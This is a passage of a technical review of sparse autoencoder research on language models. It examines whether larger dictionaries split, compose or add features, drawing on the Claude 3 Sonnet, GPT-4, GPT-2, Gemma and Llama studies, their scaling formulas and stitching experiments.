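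The team then asked what determines whether a concept has a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, and estimated how common each was by searching for the name in text similar to the SAEs' training data, though searching for the metal lead also found the verb. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency above which concepts tended to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

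In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They rise in an S-shape from rare concepts, which almost never have a latent, to common ones, which almost always do.

For the largest dictionary, N is about 12 million, so the threshold is just under one mention in 12 million tokens, or about 83 per billion. To represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents, some 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If 65% of the latents still died, it would need almost 3 billion in total.

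One weakness of the rule is that its count of live latents comes from a sample of only 10 million tokens. A latent that activated on one random token in 12 million would have a more than 40% chance of never activating in that sample, and the team would then wrongly count it as dead. Most latents also activate on things other than the name of their concept, which makes this error less likely, but the live count for the 34M dictionary is probably still somewhat too low. The problem hardly arises in the 1M dictionary, where a latent at the threshold would activate about ten times in the sample.

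### Why frequency matters

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of frequency, a dictionary with N live latents would reach about the Nth most common concept, whose frequency is proportional to 1/N. The rule would then reflect how often people write about things, and it would hold whether or not the model has a fixed number of features. Larger dictionaries would keep finding rarer concepts as long as the text contained them.

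SAE training also favours common features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training update to a feature's decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. A feature that appears once in 12 million tokens therefore gets an average update one-twelfth as large as a feature that appears once in a million, given the same error in direction. The effect also occurs with image data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on images had no latent for purple underparts on birds, apparently because too few of the photographs showed them.

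Learning rare concepts therefore takes a lot of compute. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of training data has to grow in proportion to N. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would grow with the square of N. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute. In the team's scaling experiments, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so larger dictionaries had fewer training examples per latent.

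It is unclear whether the SAE's training data or Sonnet's determines which concepts get latents. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. Sonnet may never have formed features for some rare elements, in which case the dictionary is correct to omit them. But if the SAE's data matters, a dictionary partly reflects the text it was trained on, and researchers could obtain latents for different concepts by changing that text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes this approach and proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts.

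The frequency rule also doesn't distinguish splitting from novelty. A new latent for a small city might be a child of an older latent for cities in the same region, or it might carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Both would raise coverage by the same amount.

### A missing latent is not missing information

A dictionary without a latent for a concept may still be able to represent it by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could identify with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Similarly, the London boroughs without a latent might each have their own combination of latents for London, local government, and particular districts or people. Some of the information could also be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

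A larger dictionary might then add a latent for New York City itself. By the coverage study's standard, this would be an improvement, since one more concept would have a latent. But the new latent could be a composition, like the "blue square" latent, in which case the dictionary could represent nothing new. Rising coverage therefore shows that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, but it is much weaker evidence that they capture more of the model's features.

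The same difficulty affects an estimate by Chris Olah, a co-author of the study, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. Olah notes that the dictionary has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he infers that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million the SAE had resolved, or more than a billion. He compares the rest to dark matter, since most features could be too rare for any SAE to find without much more efficient methods. The argument works if the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. If it represents a coffee shop by combining features for its street, type of business and name, representing a hundred more places need not take a hundred more features.

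### What the names leave out

Names like "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Bridge" describe a latent's strongest activations. AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that such names are misleading. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the bridge latent, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (clearly about it). The strongest activations nearly all matched the label. But most activations are weak, and AIZI reads the published plot as showing that the typical text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, likewise concluded that the labels are trustworthy only above a certain activation strength, which few activations reach.

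Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the latents become less specific as their activations weaken, and suggest several possible reasons. The strength of a feature may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. A latent may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, as the bridge latent seems to with other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have failed to separate the features cleanly, or overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong. They argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model. When they held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

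That is good evidence about what the direction does when it is strong. It is weaker evidence about splitting, because splitting concerns all the text that a latent covers. Comparing names might suggest that the San Francisco latent has divided neatly into eleven parts, even if the weaker activations, which are the majority, have been redistributed in some other way.

Latents can also be inactive when their subject is present. In the same issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers reported testing this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to the concepts behind four of the study's latents. Too few snippets were about the bridge to test its latent. The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were inactive on most of the snippets that Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10. For example, the brain sciences latent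 did not activate on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres, nor the tourist attractions latent on one about Angkor Wat.

Where the brain sciences latent did not activate, the researchers often found that other relevant latents did, including one that activates near the word "brain". They suggest that a family of complementary latents covers each broad subject, much as several latents together covered Arabic script in the one-layer model. This pattern was clearest in the larger dictionaries. Even together, the latents they could interpret did not account for every clear instance of a subject.

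Two of the three latents, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, come from the 1M dictionary. A latent that looks like a broad parent may therefore already be one part of a family, and a researcher who follows only that latent into larger dictionaries could miss the rest. So the number of children a latent seems to have depends partly on how concepts happened to be split among the smaller dictionary's latents.

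### How typical the examples are

The San Francisco split shows that splitting can happen in a production model with millions of latents, but not how often it happens. Templeton and colleagues chose the three neighbourhoods because they were interesting, and did not report what share of the 1M latents split, survived unchanged or disappeared. Their online catalogue includes 1,000 randomly selected latents from each dictionary, as a commenter on the blog post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* pointed out. These help a reader judge how easy the typical latent is to interpret, but random samples contain few related latents, so they are of little use for finding splits.

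AIZI did a rough check using the study's list of latents that might matter for AI safety. AIZI found counterparts among the listed 34M latents for fewer than a third of the 22 listed 1M latents, and concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. The result is hard to interpret because the list is only a selection, so the missing counterparts may be in the 34M dictionary but not on the list. Some of the matches are also loose. One pairs "villainous plots to take over the world" with "expressions of desire to seize power", but the second latent could be a child of the first, a neighbour or a different concept.

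The team also did not test whether the families nest, for instance by checking that each of the eleven San Francisco latents descends from exactly one of the two in the 4M dictionary. The share of dead latents rises steeply across the three dictionaries, so any trend across them mixes the effect of size with that of training problems. The GPT-4 dictionary largely avoids this because it has far fewer dead latents.

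Templeton and colleagues mention "messy feature splitting" as a possible source of illusions. If an SAE grouped the fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently, some of their findings on those subjects might change. They had seen no evidence of this, but they had not looked for it systematically.

Anthropic's researchers do not believe they have found nearly all the features even in the one layer they studied, and think they are quite likely short by orders of magnitude. Finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. They hope for SAEs that take less computing power to run or that learn rare features from less data. They have no estimate of the total number of features, do not know how they would recognise a complete set, and doubt whether counting towards one is the right way to think about the problem.

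## What the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary adds

Gao and colleagues published their study of GPT-4 in June 2024, a month after the Claude 3 Sonnet study. The main text doesn't trace any parent latent to its children in a larger dictionary, so its evidence on splitting is indirect. The study is relevant here mainly because the team measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. If GPT-4 had a fixed number of features, there might be a sign of it in those measurements.

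### More live latents than the largest Claude dictionary

The SAE reads the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team wanted a layer late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They trained on 40 billion tokens in passages of 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A latent for anything that takes pages of text to develop was unlikely to appear.

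With 7% of its latents dead, the dictionary has about 15.6 million live ones, a third more than the 34M Claude dictionary has. The team trained its smaller dictionaries to convergence, the point where further training stops helping, but lacked the compute to do so for this one. A comparison across sizes would therefore still mix the effects of size and training.

To test how much of GPT-4's behaviour the dictionary captures, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute, so by this measure the 15.6 million live latents still miss a lot of what GPT-4 uses. An older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, gives the same dictionary a score of 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrust the older measure because zeroing the residual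 stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

### Related latents in the appendices

At a fixed L0, the most common activation rate among latents falls as dictionaries grow, but as with the GPT-2 and Claude dictionaries, rarer latents alone are not evidence of splitting. Some broad latents also survive undivided in larger dictionaries. The team manually inspected the most frequently active latents in GPT-2 small dictionaries that differed in size and other training choices, and kept finding the same ones. One is active on about 40% of tokens and activates more and more strongly towards the end of a passage. Others respond to early positions (35%), to the first token (30%) and to repetitive text such as lists of dates (20%). These four are far broader than the base64 or San Francisco latents, however.

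The same search also found latents that probably match no feature. The ten most active latents often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the rarer latent of each pair always looked meaningless. Gao and colleagues suspect that training failed in these cases, and that the rarer latent cancels unwanted activations of the more common one. A count of live latents would include both latents in each pair.

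One appendix looks for groups of latents, but at a much coarser level than families. Elhage and colleagues had discussed whether features lie in separate subspaces. To check, the GPT-4 team used singular value decomposition to find the main perpendicular axes of the latents' encoder vectors. They recorded how strongly each latent used each axis, then used UMAP to arrange the latents in a line with similar ones near each other. The latents formed two groups with a fuzzy boundary. About 25% of them mostly use one quarter of the dimensions, and the other 75% mostly use the rest. Latents in the smaller group each respond to fewer than about 100 different vocabulary tokens, while some in the larger group respond to as many as 1,000.

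Gao and colleagues don't name the model in the appendix. Their plot has about 30,000 latents and somewhat more than 600 axes, which would fit a GPT-2 small dictionary of 32,768 latents (that model has 768 dimensions) and rules out the 16-million-latent one. The encoder vectors also differ in length between the two groups, which can affect the decomposition and may partly explain the separation. In any case, splitting the whole dictionary into two groups can't show whether a particular set of narrow latents shares a parent.

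### How the error falls

The most useful result for the question of a true count is a formula for the error that remains when training converges. The error is normalised, meaning that the team divided it by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0.30 means that the SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, Gao and colleagues fitted

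L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n, so it is a floor that no increase in dictionary size removes, which the team calls the irreducible loss. For k = 32, ln k is about 3.47, and the formula simplifies to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

| Latents | Shrinking term | Floor | Total error |
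|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2²⁰) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16 million (2²⁴) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.199 | 0.216 |

Going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the error from about 0.36 to 0.30. At 16 million, the floor accounts for two-thirds of the error, and halving the remaining third would take about 70 times as many latents. The last two rows are included because *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the study, suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of features.

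All four rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues' plotted fit seems to cover only dictionaries with fewer than a million latents, and they left the 16-million-latent dictionary out of the series because it wasn't fully trained.

### Why the floor is not a feature count

The floor is a level of error that the GPT-4 formula approaches as the dictionary grows but never reaches, so it doesn't correspond to a size at which a dictionary runs out of features to find. The formula also has no bend like the one in Anthropic's 2023 tests on artificial data, where the plot bent sharply at the correct number of components.

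The floor also depends on k, falling from 0.199 with 32 active latents to 0.177 with 128, whereas the number of features in GPT-4 can't depend on a setting that researchers choose for the SAE. The floor's value is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues got 0.09 when they fitted the error against training compute instead, while the formula above gives 0.157 even at k = 512, the largest k they plotted.

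The team had not expected the error to have a floor, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but they included one because the formula fitted much worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that some part may be unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian data, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. At those rates, a 16-fold increase in dictionary size reduces the error by 10% instead of 51%. Error that falls so slowly would look almost constant over the sizes that anyone can train, and it would not come from undiscovered features. The experiment also shows that larger dictionaries reconstruct noise better, even though noise has no features to find.

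Later work on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, supports the view that missing features explain only part of the leftover error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) split an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation vector can predict and a part that it can't. In middle layers, at a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew more than tenfold. A new SAE trained only on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately and produced less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable part. Engels and colleagues infer that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that lack a latent. The predictable part did shrink as dictionaries grew, so some of the error probably does come from missing features, but their number can't be worked out from the total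 error.

Curvature is another possible cause. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, repeated the fit with 844 public dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, though only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the floor was higher where the activations lay on more curved, higher-dimensional surfaces, but they treat this result as only suggestive. Their experiment on 150 artificial surfaces is cleaner because they could vary curvature and dimension separately. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, and curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest dictionary size. Curved structure can also make the number of latents a misleading measure of how many features an SAE has learned. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in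 *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe conditions under which an SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents.

### Perfect reconstruction that explains nothing

The unlimited dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe, with one active latent per token, shows why falling error is weak evidence that finer latents are real. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, as in the earlier example of line angles, 360 latents one degree apart put every point within half a degree of a latent. The squared error is then less than 0.01% of the point's squared length. With 3,600 latents, the largest squared error is a hundred times smaller. Each latent in the smaller dictionary has about ten children in the larger one, which have nearly the same direction as the parent and divide its range of angles.

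Nothing in the data determines where the dictionary divides the circle, even though this looks like an ideal case of splitting. Rotating all 3,600 latents by a twentieth of a degree would give different latents that reconstruct the data equally well. In the limit of ever more latents, each one identifies a single direction but not what that direction has in common with any other.

In a space with many dimensions, the same method needs an impractical number of latents. If activations filled all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small evenly, reducing the error to 0.2 with one active latent would take more than 10²⁵⁰ latents. The error can therefore seem to have a floor at every practical dictionary size, even though it has none in principle.

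Real dictionaries are far from this limit and use many latents at once, but they get some of the same benefit from size. Picking one latent out of 1 million conveys about 20 bits of information, and picking one out of 16 million conveys about 24, so with 32 active latents the larger dictionary has about 128 extra bits to describe each token. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair for this reason. The drop from 0.36 to 0.30 could come from latents that match the model's own distinctions, from dividing the space more finely, or from both.

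### Other measures of quality

Because of this problem, the team also scored dictionaries in ways that don't rely on reconstruction error alone. Most of these tests used GPT-2 small, and larger dictionaries generally did better on them.

One of the team's tests gives some evidence about splitting. The team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or telling base64 from ordinary text, and found the single latent that best predicted each answer. If larger dictionaries split every broad latent into narrower ones, no single latent would cover a whole task, and scores should get worse. Scores generally improved, which suggests that larger dictionaries keep usable latents for at least some broad concepts. This evidence is limited because a larger dictionary offers more candidates, and because the test uses each latent's value before the TopK rule is applied, so a broad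 latent can score well even on tokens where narrower ones have displaced it. The published scores for individual tasks come only from the 16-million-latent dictionary, so they don't show how the base64 score changed as the dictionary grew.

Another test measured whether simple patterns of words could predict when a latent activates. This became easier with more latents and fewer active at once, but narrow latents are easier to describe whether or not the model uses the distinctions they capture. Gao and colleagues also warn that loose descriptions become a bigger problem as latents get more specific. They cite an earlier case in which an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly for something that activated only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A researcher comparing such labels could easily mistake a child latent for its parent.

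The GPT-4 latents are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 small latents. Most GPT-2 small latents seemed to make sense even on randomly chosen activations, but a large fraction of the random activations of GPT-4 latents did not fit one clear meaning. OpenAI says many GPT-4 latents activate with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their usual concept. The team did find specific latents, including some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings and others that respond to the same concept in several languages. OpenAI thinks more latents and longer training might fix the unclear ones. Much of the dictionary may therefore still be too coarse at 16 million latents, or it may not have been trained for long enough.

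Larger language models also seem to need larger dictionaries. In a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, Gao and colleagues found that bigger models needed more latents to reach the same error at k = 32, and that error fell more slowly as their dictionaries grew. Bigger models may well have more features, but they also tend to have wider residual streams, so 32 latents have to reconstruct more dimensions. The team did not separate the two effects.

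OpenAI released a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer that shows text that activates each latent. So outside researchers can't compare decoder directions between GPT-4 dictionaries, and have had to study splitting in smaller, open models.

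## Matching latents between small and large dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared whole dictionaries rather than chosen examples such as the base64 and San Francisco families. They asked whether each latent in the larger of two dictionaries adds information or repeats what the smaller one already has. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries they had trained on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty for each. They then repeated the main steps on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. These two come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection that covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

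### Inserting and swapping latents

Because an SAE's reconstruction adds up the contributions of its active latents, a latent can be moved unchanged from one dictionary to another if both were trained on activations from the same place in the same model. Leask and colleagues call this transfer SAE stitching. The latent keeps its encoder vector, so it activates on the same tokens, and it keeps its decoder direction. The constant vectors of the GPT-2 dictionaries are nearly identical (their cosine similarity is at least 0.997), so mixing them does little harm.

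The test is whether inserting a latent from the large dictionary into the small one lowers or raises the error. Suppose some property adds 3 units along a certain direction. If the small dictionary doesn't represent this property, the squared error from it is 9, and inserting a latent that adds the 3 units reduces the error to 0. If the small dictionary already adds those units, the new latent adds them again, and the error rises from 0 to 9. A latent that lowers the error counts as novel, and Leask and colleagues call the redundant ones reconstruction latents.

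Insertion alone is an unfair test of the children of a split. In the earlier example with coordinates, the parent reconstructs (0.9, 0.44, 0) with a squared error of 0.19. Adding the child that matches this vector exactly changes the reconstruction to (1.8, 0.44, 0) and raises the error to 0.81. The child reduces the error only if the parent is removed.

Trying every combination of insertions and removals would take far too much compute, so Leask and colleagues used the cosine similarity of decoder directions as a guide:

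1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one.
2. If this is below 0.7, treat the latent as novel and insert it.
3. Link each remaining latent to every small-dictionary latent with which its similarity is above 0.7.
4. Take each group of latents that these links connect, remove its members from the small dictionary, and put in its members from the larger one.

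### From 768 latents to 1,536

In the 1,536-latent dictionary, 657 latents (43%) had no match above 0.7 in the 768-latent dictionary. In an earlier post on the same experiments, Bussmann and Leask report that 628 of these lowered the error when inserted individually. Inserting all 657 cut the error by almost 10%. The "make sure" latent is one of the 657, and the error pattern described for it holds on average across the group.

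| Stage | Latents | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dictionary | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| After inserting the novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.5 |
| Larger dictionary, after the swaps | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

The insertions raise L0 by half, and the swaps then undo most of that rise. Each step accounts for roughly half of the total fall in error. Nearly all swaps lower L0 when made individually, but most raise the error, probably because the latents in a dictionary train together and each compensates for what its neighbours miss. A group moved alone loses this compensation. Leask and colleagues continued the chain through 3,072 and 6,144 latents to 12,288, and both steps lowered the error on average.

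These counts give a rough idea of how the larger dictionary uses its 768 extra latents. Its other 879 latents match at most 768 in the smaller dictionary. If every latent in the smaller dictionary has a match, 879 latents cover what 768 did, so only 111 of the extra latents went into finer division and 657 went into new directions. The San Francisco family gave the opposite impression, because it grew in step with the number of live latents. But GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the smaller dictionary has only one latent per dimension and was bound to miss a lot.

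Other pairs seem to have fewer novel latents. Bussmann and Leask give the share as about 35% in their summary, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one-third when a dictionary doubles. At one-third, a dictionary that grows from 3,000 to 6,000 latents has 2,000 novel ones, and the other 4,000 cover what the original 3,000 did. Splitting and composition would then account for about a third of the added latents.

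Some latents would go unmatched even between dictionaries of the same size, because no two training runs give identical dictionaries. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so retraining can explain why about 6% of latents go unmatched, but not 43%. This baseline may not hold for every kind of SAE. These dictionaries were trained with an L1 penalty, and EleutherAI notes that earlier work found such dictionaries quite stable across training runs. It suggests that stability may depend on the SAE's design.

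### How much depends on the cut-off

Bussmann and Leask describe the choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. Insertions mostly lower the error below about that value and raise it above, but 281 of the 879 latents above 0.7 also lowered it. Judged only by the effect of insertion, 909 latents (59%) add something to the smaller dictionary. Some of the 281 may carry detail that their parents lack. Others may be redundant but still help a little, because an L1 penalty makes a dictionary underestimate activations, and a weakly active extra latent can make up part of the shortfall.

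For the Gemma pair, the change came at about 0.4, so Leask and colleagues used that as the threshold instead. A latent whose best match is 0.5 therefore counts as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, and the two models' shares of novel latents are not comparable. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the 16,384-latent Gemma dictionary was trained on 4 billion tokens and the 32,768-latent one on 8 billion, so some of the new latents may be due to longer training rather than the larger size.

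A latent that falls below the cut-off can still be related to the smaller dictionary. For example, the "make sure" latent has a cosine of 0.35 with its closest match, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note". If directions were random, the best match among 768 candidates in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine a little over 0.1. "Novel" therefore means that most of a latent's direction is new.

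Suvorikova and colleagues match latents without a cut-off. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then find the assignment of weights from one dictionary to the latents of another that most favors pairs that activate together. A latent can divide its weight among several counterparts, so the method can represent splitting. In one pair of 64-latent dictionaries, a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its weight to a single counterpart, but this made up only about 55% of the counterpart's own weight, a difference that a yes-or-no match would hide. Their experiments compare dictionaries of equal size with different random starting points, so they test the method on retrained dictionaries but not on larger ones.

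The 0.7 cut-off can also be used to check roughly whether larger dictionaries stop adding new directions. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent dictionary and worked upwards, keeping only latents with a cosine below 0.7 to every latent already kept. They had 1,425 latents after including the 1,536-latent dictionary, about 10,500 after the 12,288-latent one and about 40,000 after the 49,152-latent one. Between the last two totals, dictionary size grew fourfold and the number of latents kept grew 3.8-fold, so there is little sign of a limit in this range.

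After Bussmann and Leask retrained its decoder, the pool of 40,000 latents had a lower error than the 98,304-latent dictionary. But it used far more latents at once. At about 10,500 latents, its L0 was already 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that weakening the sparsity penalty would also lower the error by letting more latents be active.

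### Latents with more than one parent

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents in larger dictionaries are highly similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Such a latent may lie between two similar latents or be a composition of two different ones. Larger dictionaries therefore do more than divide up the latents of smaller ones, since division alone would give every reconstruction latent a single parent.

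The example of three colours and three shapes shows what happens when stitching inserts a composed latent. Suppose a blue square has the activation vector (1, 1, 0), with "blue" along the first axis and "square" along the second. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs this vector exactly with two active latents. Inserting the "blue square" latent from the nine-latent dictionary doubles the reconstruction to (2, 2, 0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 2, so the latent adds no information.

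For the swap, "blue square" links to both "blue" and "square" because its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. "Blue" also links to "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and further links of this kind join all fifteen latents into one group. Replacing the six single-attribute latents with the nine color-shape latents keeps the reconstruction error at zero and halves L0 from two to one, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

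This saving requires a larger dictionary: ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones. Combined latents also represent unfamiliar inputs less well. For example, the six-latent dictionary can still represent the blue in a blue star, while the nine-latent one has no latent for blue alone.

A cut-off of 0.7 detects only nearly even mixtures. If the "blue square" direction were (0.8, 0.6, 0), it would link to "blue" but not to "square", and would look like an ordinary child of "blue". A latent that combined three perpendicular directions equally would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, and would look novel. Some apparent splits and novel latents could therefore be compositions. The insertion test limits how many of the apparently novel latents can be compositions, because a latent that only combines things the smaller dictionary already reconstructs should raise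 the error, and 628 of the 657 lowered it. Nothing similar limits how many of the apparent splits can be compositions. Leask and colleagues show examples of connected groups but do not say what share of latents have several parents.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether dictionaries treat properties as separate parts in ordinary phrases. For 200 sequences of phrases, they gave language models a noun such as "shovel", then added up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. If latents add up, "yellow" should bring in new latents and leave those for "shovel" active. Wide enough SAEs behaved this way on artificial data. On real models, the changes in the active latents did not match how people judge the change in meaning, and Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents do not combine so simply. Merged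 latents, such as one for "yellow shovel", could cause this, but the model may also represent "shovel" differently after reading "yellow".

### Breaking latents down into meta-latents

To look for compositions more widely, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. Each training example is one latent's direction. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. The meta-SAE describes each direction with about four meta-latents on average, so each meta-latent helps describe about 85 directions on average.

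One of the 49,152 latents activates on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents concern:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- Germany
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

A latent for rugby similarly breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

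The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5%, so the latents clearly share a lot of structure. The remaining variance, close to half, may include what is specific to each latent. For example, science, fame, Germany and a capital E fit the German scientist Paul Ehrlich as well as they fit Einstein. What distinguishes Einstein could be in the unexplained variance, and it may or may not divide further.

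Leask and colleagues also tested whether the breakdowns make sense. They showed GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. A rough idea of the subject is enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for rugby, but it would be harder to pick it out from latents for other physicists. GPT-4o-mini also wrote each meta-latent's explanation from the latents that use it, including the one being tested, though this probably matters little when 85 latents use the meta-latent.

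Comparing meta-latents with a smaller dictionary gives better evidence. Many of the 2,304 meta-latents point in nearly the same direction as latents in the 3,072-latent dictionary, which Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2's activations in the usual way. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from ordinary dictionaries and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. The parts that the meta-SAE finds are therefore not specific to its method, and latents in small dictionaries can serve as approximate building blocks for those in large ones.

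This does not show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from those parts. If features with similar effects have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues argued, separate features for Einstein and other scientists would share a component, and a meta-SAE would find it. The meta-latents may also be compositions, because a meta-SAE is itself an SAE, trained to keep few latents active and with a size that researchers choose.

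### Whether this rules out canonical units

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible parts. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but this alone does not contradict the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues, which concerned a dictionary of unlimited size and predicts that smaller ones will be incomplete. Composition is a more serious problem. If a growing dictionary gains missing latents but also merges existing ones, its latents become more divisible as it becomes more complete, so no dictionary size gives a set that is both complete and indivisible.

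The strength of this argument depends on how much of the growth is composition. The stitching results don't settle this, since they give no count and a cut-off of 0.7 can misclassify compositions as splits. The meta-SAE results suggest that shared parts are common, but they leave 45% of the variance unexplained, so they don't show that a latent is only the sum of its parts. Someone who believes in canonical units could reply that Einstein is one, and that its direction resembles those for Germany and physics because the model uses all three in similar ways.

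Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 34M dictionary is about 340 times as large as their largest, and their stitching chain stopped at 12,288 latents. Their largest dictionary, though, has 98,304 latents, or 128 for every dimension of GPT-2 small, so it is not obviously small for the model it describes. The insertion test would also work on the Claude dictionaries and could show whether the earthquake latents are novel.

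Leask and colleagues also looked for a dictionary size that works best in practice. In one test, they used the single most useful latent to answer yes-or-no questions from eight datasets, on topics such as the language of a text or whether a review was positive. The effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. In another, they removed up to 50 latents related to one concept and checked whether this impaired detection of that concept alone. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every increase in size. They therefore advise choosing a size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

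### Larger open dictionaries

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, reached a more favourable conclusion about large dictionaries. They trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then took one layer-15 latent, for historical events that harmed humanity, and collected its 24 nearest neighbours in a larger dictionary and six in each of two smaller ones. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The lowest cosine similarity among them is 0.28, compared with a maximum of about 0.1 among tens of thousands of random directions, so the family is not a product of chance.

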